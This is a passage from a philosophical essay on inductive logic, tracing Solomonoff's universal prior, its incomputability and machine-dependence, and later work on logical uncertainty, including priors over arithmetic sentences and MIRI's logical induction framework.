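A similar limit holds for sequences that nobody can predict perfectly, such as draws from an urn in which 90% of the balls are black. M is equivalent to a weighted average of many priors, including every computable one. If a computable method has weight w in this average, M gives every sequence at least w times the probability that the method gives it. M's total loss therefore exceeds the method's by at most log(1/w) bits. c* is computable, so the average includes it. If its weight were 2^(−50), M's total loss would never exceed that of c* by more than 50 bits, however long the sequence.

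This limit holds on every sequence, even one that no program could produce, so it does not require nature to be computable. If a computable random process generates the data, the predictions also converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

### The case for calling induction solved

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, write that it can be argued "that the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference is solved". They argue that any inductive problem, including classification and the estimation of quantities, can be restated as sequence prediction. A prior that works for all computable sequences would then be general enough for science, and they compare its role in induction to that of standard set theory in mathematics.

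They also think the prior satisfies two old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the evidence, and M keeps every program that does. M also gives shorter programs more weight, in line with William of Ockham's razor, which favours simple theories. The prior thus offers an answer to how much initial weight each kind of regularity should have, which Carnap left to judgment.

### Why nobody can calculate the predictions

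Putnam's theorem still applies to M, which learns every computable pattern and therefore cannot have computable predictions. A program can estimate M(x) by running more inputs for longer, adding 2^(−L) whenever it finds another shortest input that prints x. The total rises towards M(x), but there is no general way to tell how far below M(x) it remains. An input that has printed nothing for a billion steps may print something later, and Turing proved that no program can always determine whether another program will ever finish.

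Predictions are even harder to compute, because M(x1)/M(x) is a ratio of two such totals. Suppose the search has so far found 0.020 for x1 and 0.025 for x, which gives a prediction of 0.8. A slow five-bit input then prints x followed by 0. This adds about 0.031 to the total for x, and the prediction drops to 0.36. The predictions are only limit-computable, which means the estimates converge to the right value, but nobody ever knows how close they are, and later estimates can be worse than earlier ones.

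Another difficulty is that M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x), because some inputs make the machine print x and then nothing more. Solomonoff proposed rescaling these values into proper probabilities, but the rescaled prior is still only limit-computable.

Solomonoff saw incomputability as a strength and liked to say, "It's not a bug, it's a feature!" He argued that for any computable method, there are patterns it will never consider, however much time it has. That is correct, and it is essentially the result Putnam used as an objection. In *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff adds that incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction", since people can search for short programs and use the best they find.

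Anyone who does this has to stop searching at some point and make a prediction. Sterkenburg points out that if a program decides when to stop, the method is computable and so fails to learn some computable pattern. If no program can make that decision, no program can carry out the method. He also questions the need for Levin's construction. Someone willing to accept an incomputable prior could instead take a weighted average of all computable probability measures, which Solomonoff also considered. This average learns the same patterns, and its probabilities sum to one.

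### The choice of machine

M depends on the choice of universal machine, and there are infinitely many. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, considers a sequence that begins with ten 0s. On a natural machine, the program that prints 0s forever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then only 1s. But one can design a "gruesome" machine, named after Goodman's predicate "grue", on which the second program is shorter. If the lengths are 10 and 20 bits on the natural machine, the program for endless 0s starts with 1,024 times the weight of the other. A gruesome machine that swaps the lengths also reverses these odds. Observing ten 0s doesn't change the odds on either machine, because both programs start by printing ten 0s.

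Solomonoff believed that his theory overcame the dependence on language that had troubled him in Carnap's work. His main reason was that any universal machine can simulate any other. If a 100-bit instruction makes machine A behave like machine B, then A's prior for any sequence is at least 2^(−100) times B's. This factor stays the same however long the sequence grows. But it can be tiny, because the theory doesn't limit the instruction's length.

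The choice of machine therefore resembles the choice of λ, which also matters most when there are few data. Carnap's methods with different positive, finite values of λ all approach the observed frequency as data accumulate. Universal priors for different machines also tend to converge, although they never agree on some exceptional sequences. Neither kind of convergence helps someone who must predict the eleventh term after seeing ten. The choice of machine is far broader than the choice of λ, because it affects the starting weight of every pattern. Someone must also decide, before any machine can run, whether a 1 stands for "red" or for Goodman's date-dependent property S.

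### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of the universal prior usually answer the objection about machines by appealing to convergence, and the objection about incomputability by appealing to approximations. Neth argues that they cannot use both answers. The convergence theorem applies to priors that agree on which events have probability zero, as all universal priors do. But a usable approximation must be computable, so by Putnam's argument it gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Another approximation may give probability zero to a different sequence, and then the theorem does not apply.

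Two computable priors can continue to disagree however much evidence accumulates. Suppose the first is Carnap's c†, which always gives the next term a probability of 1/2 of being 0, and the second divides its weight equally between c† and the hypothesis that every term is 0. If the data are all 0s, the second prior gives the next 0 a probability of about 0.9995 after ten terms, while the first still gives it 1/2 after a million. Before any data are observed, the second prior gives a probability of 1/2 to every term being 0.

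One reply is to accept only approximations that agree on what is impossible, but together these would rule out some computable sequences in advance, which a universal prior was supposed to avoid. Another reply is that a reasoner's real prior is M, and the approximation is only a tool for reporting it. Neth doubts that a person or physical machine can have a prior that no program can calculate.

The argument allows that sensible approximations might agree on all the data anyone will actually meet. But the convergence theorem gives no reason to expect this, so defenders would need some other reason.

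### The prior as an ideal for machine learning

Solomonoff suggested in 1997 that his prior could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for learning systems, even though none of them could implement it exactly. On this view, machine learning progresses by approximating the prior more closely as computers improve. Sterkenburg finds little content in this idea, because for any computable method one can choose a universal machine and a limit on computing time that make the method count as an approximation. Every learning system ever built would then qualify, as would c†, which never learns anything.

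As advice, the ideal amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible. It doesn't show which of two computable methods approximates M better, because neither can learn every computable pattern, which is the ability that made M attractive. Sterkenburg thinks that arguing for a particular machine as the most natural one would amount to arguing for a particular set of assumptions about the data.

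He also doubts that M vindicates Ockham's razor. M's guarantees follow from giving every computable method a positive weight in the average. They would still hold, with different constants, if complicated methods had larger weights for a while before the weights tailed off. The same family of priors has equivalent definitions in which the input bits do not come from fair coin tosses, and these definitions do not directly link short programs to high probability.

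Researchers still invoke Solomonoff's prior to try to explain why neural networks work well on new data. Mingard and colleagues (2025) set a network's parameters at random and recorded which functions it computed. Functions that a standard compression method could describe briefly came up far more often than complicated ones, and they noted a resemblance to the prior. Sterkenburg considers the finding interesting and possibly significant, but he sees it as evidence of one particular bias, measured by one kind of compression. He recommends investigating which kinds of data that bias suits.

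## Priors over mathematical sentences and logical uncertainty

Someone who knows the definition of pi may still not know whether its 87,653rd digit is a 7. The definition already settles the digit, so the person lacks only the calculation and needs no further observation. Uncertainty of this kind, about what follows from what one already accepts, is called logical uncertainty.

Carnap's functions cannot represent logical uncertainty. A logical truth holds in every state-description, so its probability is 1, and c(h, e) is 1 whenever h follows from e, even if nobody has noticed. This is a reasonable demand in the four-ball language, where anyone can check all sixteen cases. In a language that includes arithmetic, the reasoner would have to know every theorem in advance, a requirement philosophers call logical omniscience.

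*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows how odd the demand is. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, because every sentence implies every mathematical truth. A sentence cannot be more probable than one it implies, so the reasoner must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

Carnap's betting argument leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a reasoner sells, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7. A bookmaker who has calculated that it is a 7 can buy the ticket for a certain profit. Only a reasoner who knows every logical fact is safe from all such bookmakers.

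### Coherent probabilities on sentences

Putnam asked that an inductive logic have a language rich enough for all of empirical science. He also asked that its probabilities be accessible, since he thought of an inductive logic as the design for a learning machine. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) take the first demand to require at least the language of arithmetic, which Carnap had briefly suggested as a base language in his 1950 book. They take the second to mean, ideally, that the probabilities are computable.

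Peano arithmetic, the usual set of axioms for the whole numbers, can describe any computation. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) calls an assignment of probabilities to sentences coherent if it meets two conditions. Every theorem must have probability 1, and if the axioms prove that two sentences are not both true, the probability that one or the other is true must be the sum of their probabilities.

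Gödel proved that these axioms leave some sentences undecided. A completion of the axioms settles every sentence without contradiction, and there are many completions. The logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that a coherent assignment of probabilities to sentences is equivalent to a probability distribution over the completions. The completions therefore play the role that state-descriptions played in Carnap's small languages.

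### The Gaifman condition

Coherence puts few constraints on the probability of general laws. A coherent reasoner can be certain that 0 has some property, that 1 has it, and so on for every number anyone can name, and still give probability zero to "every number has it". This is possible because the axioms may allow "non-standard" numbers beyond all the ordinary ones, and the exception could be among those.

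The Gaifman condition closes this gap by requiring the probability of "all x are F" to be the limit of the probabilities that the first n named cases are F. This requirement is harmless for balls in an urn. Carnap's c* satisfies it, which is one way to see why laws have probability zero under c*.

The condition has much stronger consequences in arithmetic. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. We can call this a one-layer sentence, because a finite calculation settles each case. If the conjecture is true, the axioms prove each case, so the first n cases together have probability 1 for every n, and the condition gives the conjecture probability 1. If it is false, the axioms refute some case, so the conjecture has probability 0.

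The twin prime conjecture has two layers. It says that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2. For 1,000, this means that there is such a pair above 1,000, and by the reasoning just given, that claim already has probability 1 if true and 0 if false. The same holds for every other number, so the Gaifman condition gives the whole conjecture probability 1 if true and 0 if false. Mercier and colleagues prove that this step works for any number of layers. A coherent prior that meets the Gaifman condition must therefore give every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0, which leaves no logical uncertainty.

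No program can compute a prior that assigns probability 1 to exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of those sentences, and a formula that defined this prior would also define that set. Formulas of arithmetic can define anything that is computable or limit-computable, so this prior is neither, whereas Solomonoff's M is limit-computable.

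Gaifman and Marc Snir knew about this problem in 1982. They proposed counting a prior as definable if a formula gives its values on simple observation sentences, since these determine its values on all other sentences. Mercier and colleagues object that this discards the arithmetic that the language was supposed to include. I think the objection is right, at least for anyone who wants probabilities for mathematical claims.

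### Provability in place of truth

Mercier and colleagues then drop the Gaifman condition and require only coherence, so theorems must have probability 1 but unprovable truths need not. One can build a limit-computable prior of this kind by going through all sentences in order and adding each to the axioms, or adding its negation if the sentence contradicts what is already there. A program can approximate the result by adding sentences provisionally and revising the list whenever it finds a contradiction. A single list gives only probabilities of 0 and 1, which evidence cannot change, so Mercier and colleagues take a weighted average of several lists that start from different empirical assumptions.

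No coherent prior over arithmetic is computable. If one were, a program could go through the sentences and label each one true or false, choosing a label that has positive probability together with the labels chosen so far. At least one of the two labels always does. The program would produce a consistent completion of the axioms, and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can do that.

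Limit-computability offers little reassurance because, as Mercier and colleagues point out, there is no rate of convergence here. Statisticians also rely on long-run results, but those often come with such a rate.

### Hutter's prior and Demski's prior

In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) kept the Gaifman condition and accepted incomputability so that evidence could confirm general laws. They list every sentence that is true in at least one suitable model. A model is a possible world described in full, and it is suitable if the language's own names can reveal every difference in it. For each sentence, they choose one suitable model in which it is true, and they give the i-th choice a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights, 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, sum to 1. A sentence's probability is the total weight of the chosen models in which it is true.

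If "all ravens are black" is fifth on the list, it starts with a probability of at least 1/30. Each black raven observed rules out the models in which that raven has another colour, so the law's probability approaches 1. But if the law is hundredth, its guaranteed starting probability is only 1/10,100. Logic does not determine the order of the list, just as it does not determine λ or the choice of universal machine.

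Hutter and colleagues also show why a prior must include general sentences from the start. A reasoner who uses c† stays certain that some raven is not black, however many black ones they see. Hutter and colleagues' own prior avoids this, but they call an agent that uses it "fictitious" because no program can carry out many of the agent's steps.

Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* defines a prior over theories, and a program can approximate this prior. The prior is based on a random process that draws sentences forever, with short ones more likely, and keeps only those consistent with the sentences already kept. The prior probability of a sentence is the probability that it is true in the resulting theory.

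Suppose the only sentences are A, not-A, and "A and B", with weights of 1/2, 1/4, and 1/4. The first draw determines whether A is true. A is true if the draw is A or "A and B", so its probability is 3/4. In the full version, every consistent sentence has some chance of being drawn first, and therefore has a positive probability.

No program can always tell whether sentences are consistent, so an approximation has to keep some provisionally and remove any it later finds inconsistent. Its estimates can fall as well as rise, though they still converge. An early mailing-list post, *prior over assertions*, contrasts this with Solomonoff's prior, whose estimates only rise.

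A reasoner whose probabilities become coherent in the limit can still be easy to mislead before then. Suppose a sentence A and ten others are independent, each with probability 1/2. A proof that A implies the first of the ten rules out the case where A is true and that sentence is false, so the probability of A drops to 1/3. After a proof for each of the ten, it is 1/1,025. Someone can therefore mislead the reasoner using only valid proofs, by choosing which ones to show. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* describes how such choices can push a probability arbitrarily far up or down. *An Untrollable Mathematician* reports that Sam Eisenstat later found a variant of Demski's prior that nobody can manipulate this way and that still converges to a coherent distribution.

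### Sawin and Demski's impossibility result

Demski's prior must violate the Gaifman condition because it is coherent and limit-computable. A weaker condition would require certainty only about true one-layer sentences, such as Goldbach's conjecture if it is true. Will Sawin and Demski proved in July 2013 that computable distributions that converge on believing the true one-layer sentences will disbelieve some true two-layer ones. They proved this at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on AI safety, and MIRI's *New report* (2014) gives the result.

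A limit-computable prior that gives every true one-layer sentence probability 1 must give some true two-layer sentence probability 0. The argument is roughly this. A false two-layer sentence fails for some number, and the statement that it fails there is a true one-layer sentence. The prior gives that statement probability 1, so it gives the false two-layer sentence probability 0. If every true two-layer sentence had positive probability, the two-layer sentences with positive probability would be exactly the true ones. But under a limit-computable prior, a sentence has positive probability if and only if, from some stage on, every estimate of its probability stays above a fixed positive number. Logicians have proved that no test of that form can identify exactly the true two-layer sentences.

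### Guessing before the calculation ends

Coherence in the limit is also too weak to help much with the digit of pi, where the aim is a sensible guess before the digit is computed. *Inductive Coherence* points out that an algorithm could give arbitrary probabilities to claims about a program's output until the program finishes, and only then switch to the right answer. Its probabilities would still be coherent in the limit.

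In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) therefore set a time limit for each answer. Their test uses a sequence of powers of 3 that starts with 27 and 7,625,597,484,987. The next is a tower of exponents with more than seven trillion 3s, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit. About 30.1% of powers of 3 begin with a 1, so without a better method, the reasonable probability that this one does is 0.301.

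Their algorithm reaches such values by searching for simple groups of sentences and recording what fraction of the decided sentences in each group are true. This closely resembles Carnap's use of observed frequencies, with sentences in place of balls, and choosing the group raises the same difficulty as choosing the predicates. They did not know whether the algorithm's probabilities for undecidable sentences converge.

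### Logical induction

The following year, *Logical Induction* combined good early guesses with coherence in the limit. It treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if false, so a price of 10 cents stands for a probability of 0.1. Each day a theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences, and the reasoner publishes new prices at which anyone may buy or sell.

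The traders are programs whose computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader's shares are valued under every assignment of true and false that the proofs so far have not ruled out. The trader exploits the market if, across these valuations, its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no such trader exploits it.

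If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader who buys one share a day gains 50 cents a day once the proof appears, so a trader can exploit these prices. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. If the axioms prove "A or B" but don't prove either A or B on its own, ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5 and are worth at least $10.

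This rightly weakens the old betting argument by requiring prices to be safe only from strategies that a program can work out reasonably quickly, rather than from a bookmaker who knows every theorem.

The algorithm sets prices by combining the traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and looking for prices at which the large trader has nothing to gain. Suppose that at a price of p dollars, one trader buys 0.9 − p shares of a sentence and another buys 2 × (0.3 − p), where a negative number means selling. At 50 cents, the first buys 0.4 shares and the second sells 0.4. Their orders cancel, so a large trader made up of these two would gain nothing.

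Such a price always exists because each trader's orders must change continuously with the price. Without that rule, no price would balance traders' orders for the sentence "The price of this sentence is below 50 cents," because they would buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more.

### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that prices converge in any logical inductor, meaning any market that meets the criterion. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. Similar arguments show that the limiting prices are coherent. This is consistent with the theorem of Mercier and colleagues because the coherent limit is not computable, and the prices on any given day, which are computable, may be incoherent.

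The prices can also become accurate before a proof is found. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer and longer to run. The claim that its n-th output is one of these is easy to write down but slow to prove. A logical inductor's price for the n-th claim on day n approaches a dollar, however long the proof takes. If the digits of pi are hard to predict, the inductor's probability that the n-th digit is a 7 approaches 10%.

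However, if the axioms can neither prove nor refute the general law that the program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the law's limiting probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. That is better than the zero it would get from c*, but the reasoner never becomes certain of the law, even after seeing every case. Sawin and Demski's result means that some such failure is unavoidable.

The limiting prices can also handle ordinary observations. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) add symbols that the axioms leave unconstrained and use them to represent the terms of a sequence. For some positive constant C, the limiting probability of every finite sequence is then at least C times its probability under M. The total log loss of a reasoner who used these probabilities would therefore exceed M's by at most a fixed number of bits.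 But the prices reach these limits only after infinitely many steps, and Putnam's theorem still rules out a computable method that does as well.

The theorems show that prices eventually become accurate but give no practical bound on when, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "ultimately impractical". The algorithm also has no way to concentrate on the sentences that matter for a decision. Because the criterion concerns only unlimited profits, one could replace the prices for the first million days with any others and still have a logical inductor. The criterion therefore does not determine what a reasoner should believe on a particular day, as Carnap wanted c to do.

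Ten years later, Mercier and colleagues say they are still unsure how to define a computable probability function that learns logically. They suggest requiring only that a reasoner be certain of B once it has learned both A and that A implies B. They do not cite logical induction, which partly meets this need by letting probabilities become coherent gradually.

### The line from Carnap to MIRI

*Logical Induction* cites the 1962 edition of Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability* twice. It traces to him the principle that a reasoner should not give extreme probabilities to unproved sentences, which resembles his requirement of regularity. It also lists him with Savage and Jaynes among the people who developed Bayesian probability. The 2017 paper has the same two citations.

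The MIRI researchers name other predecessors for the idea of assigning probabilities directly to sentences, the Polish logician Jerzy Łoś in 1955 and Gaifman in 1964. Hutter and colleagues cite both but not Carnap. The no-exploitation criterion comes from the betting arguments of Ramsey and de Finetti.

There is also an indirect link to Carnap, because Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm draws "significant inspiration" from Solomonoff, who had built on Carnap's work. Other similarities, such as the one between completions and state-descriptions, don't show that anyone at MIRI took the idea from Carnap. Both projects put probabilities on the sentences of a formal language, and any project that does so needs something to serve as a complete description of the world.
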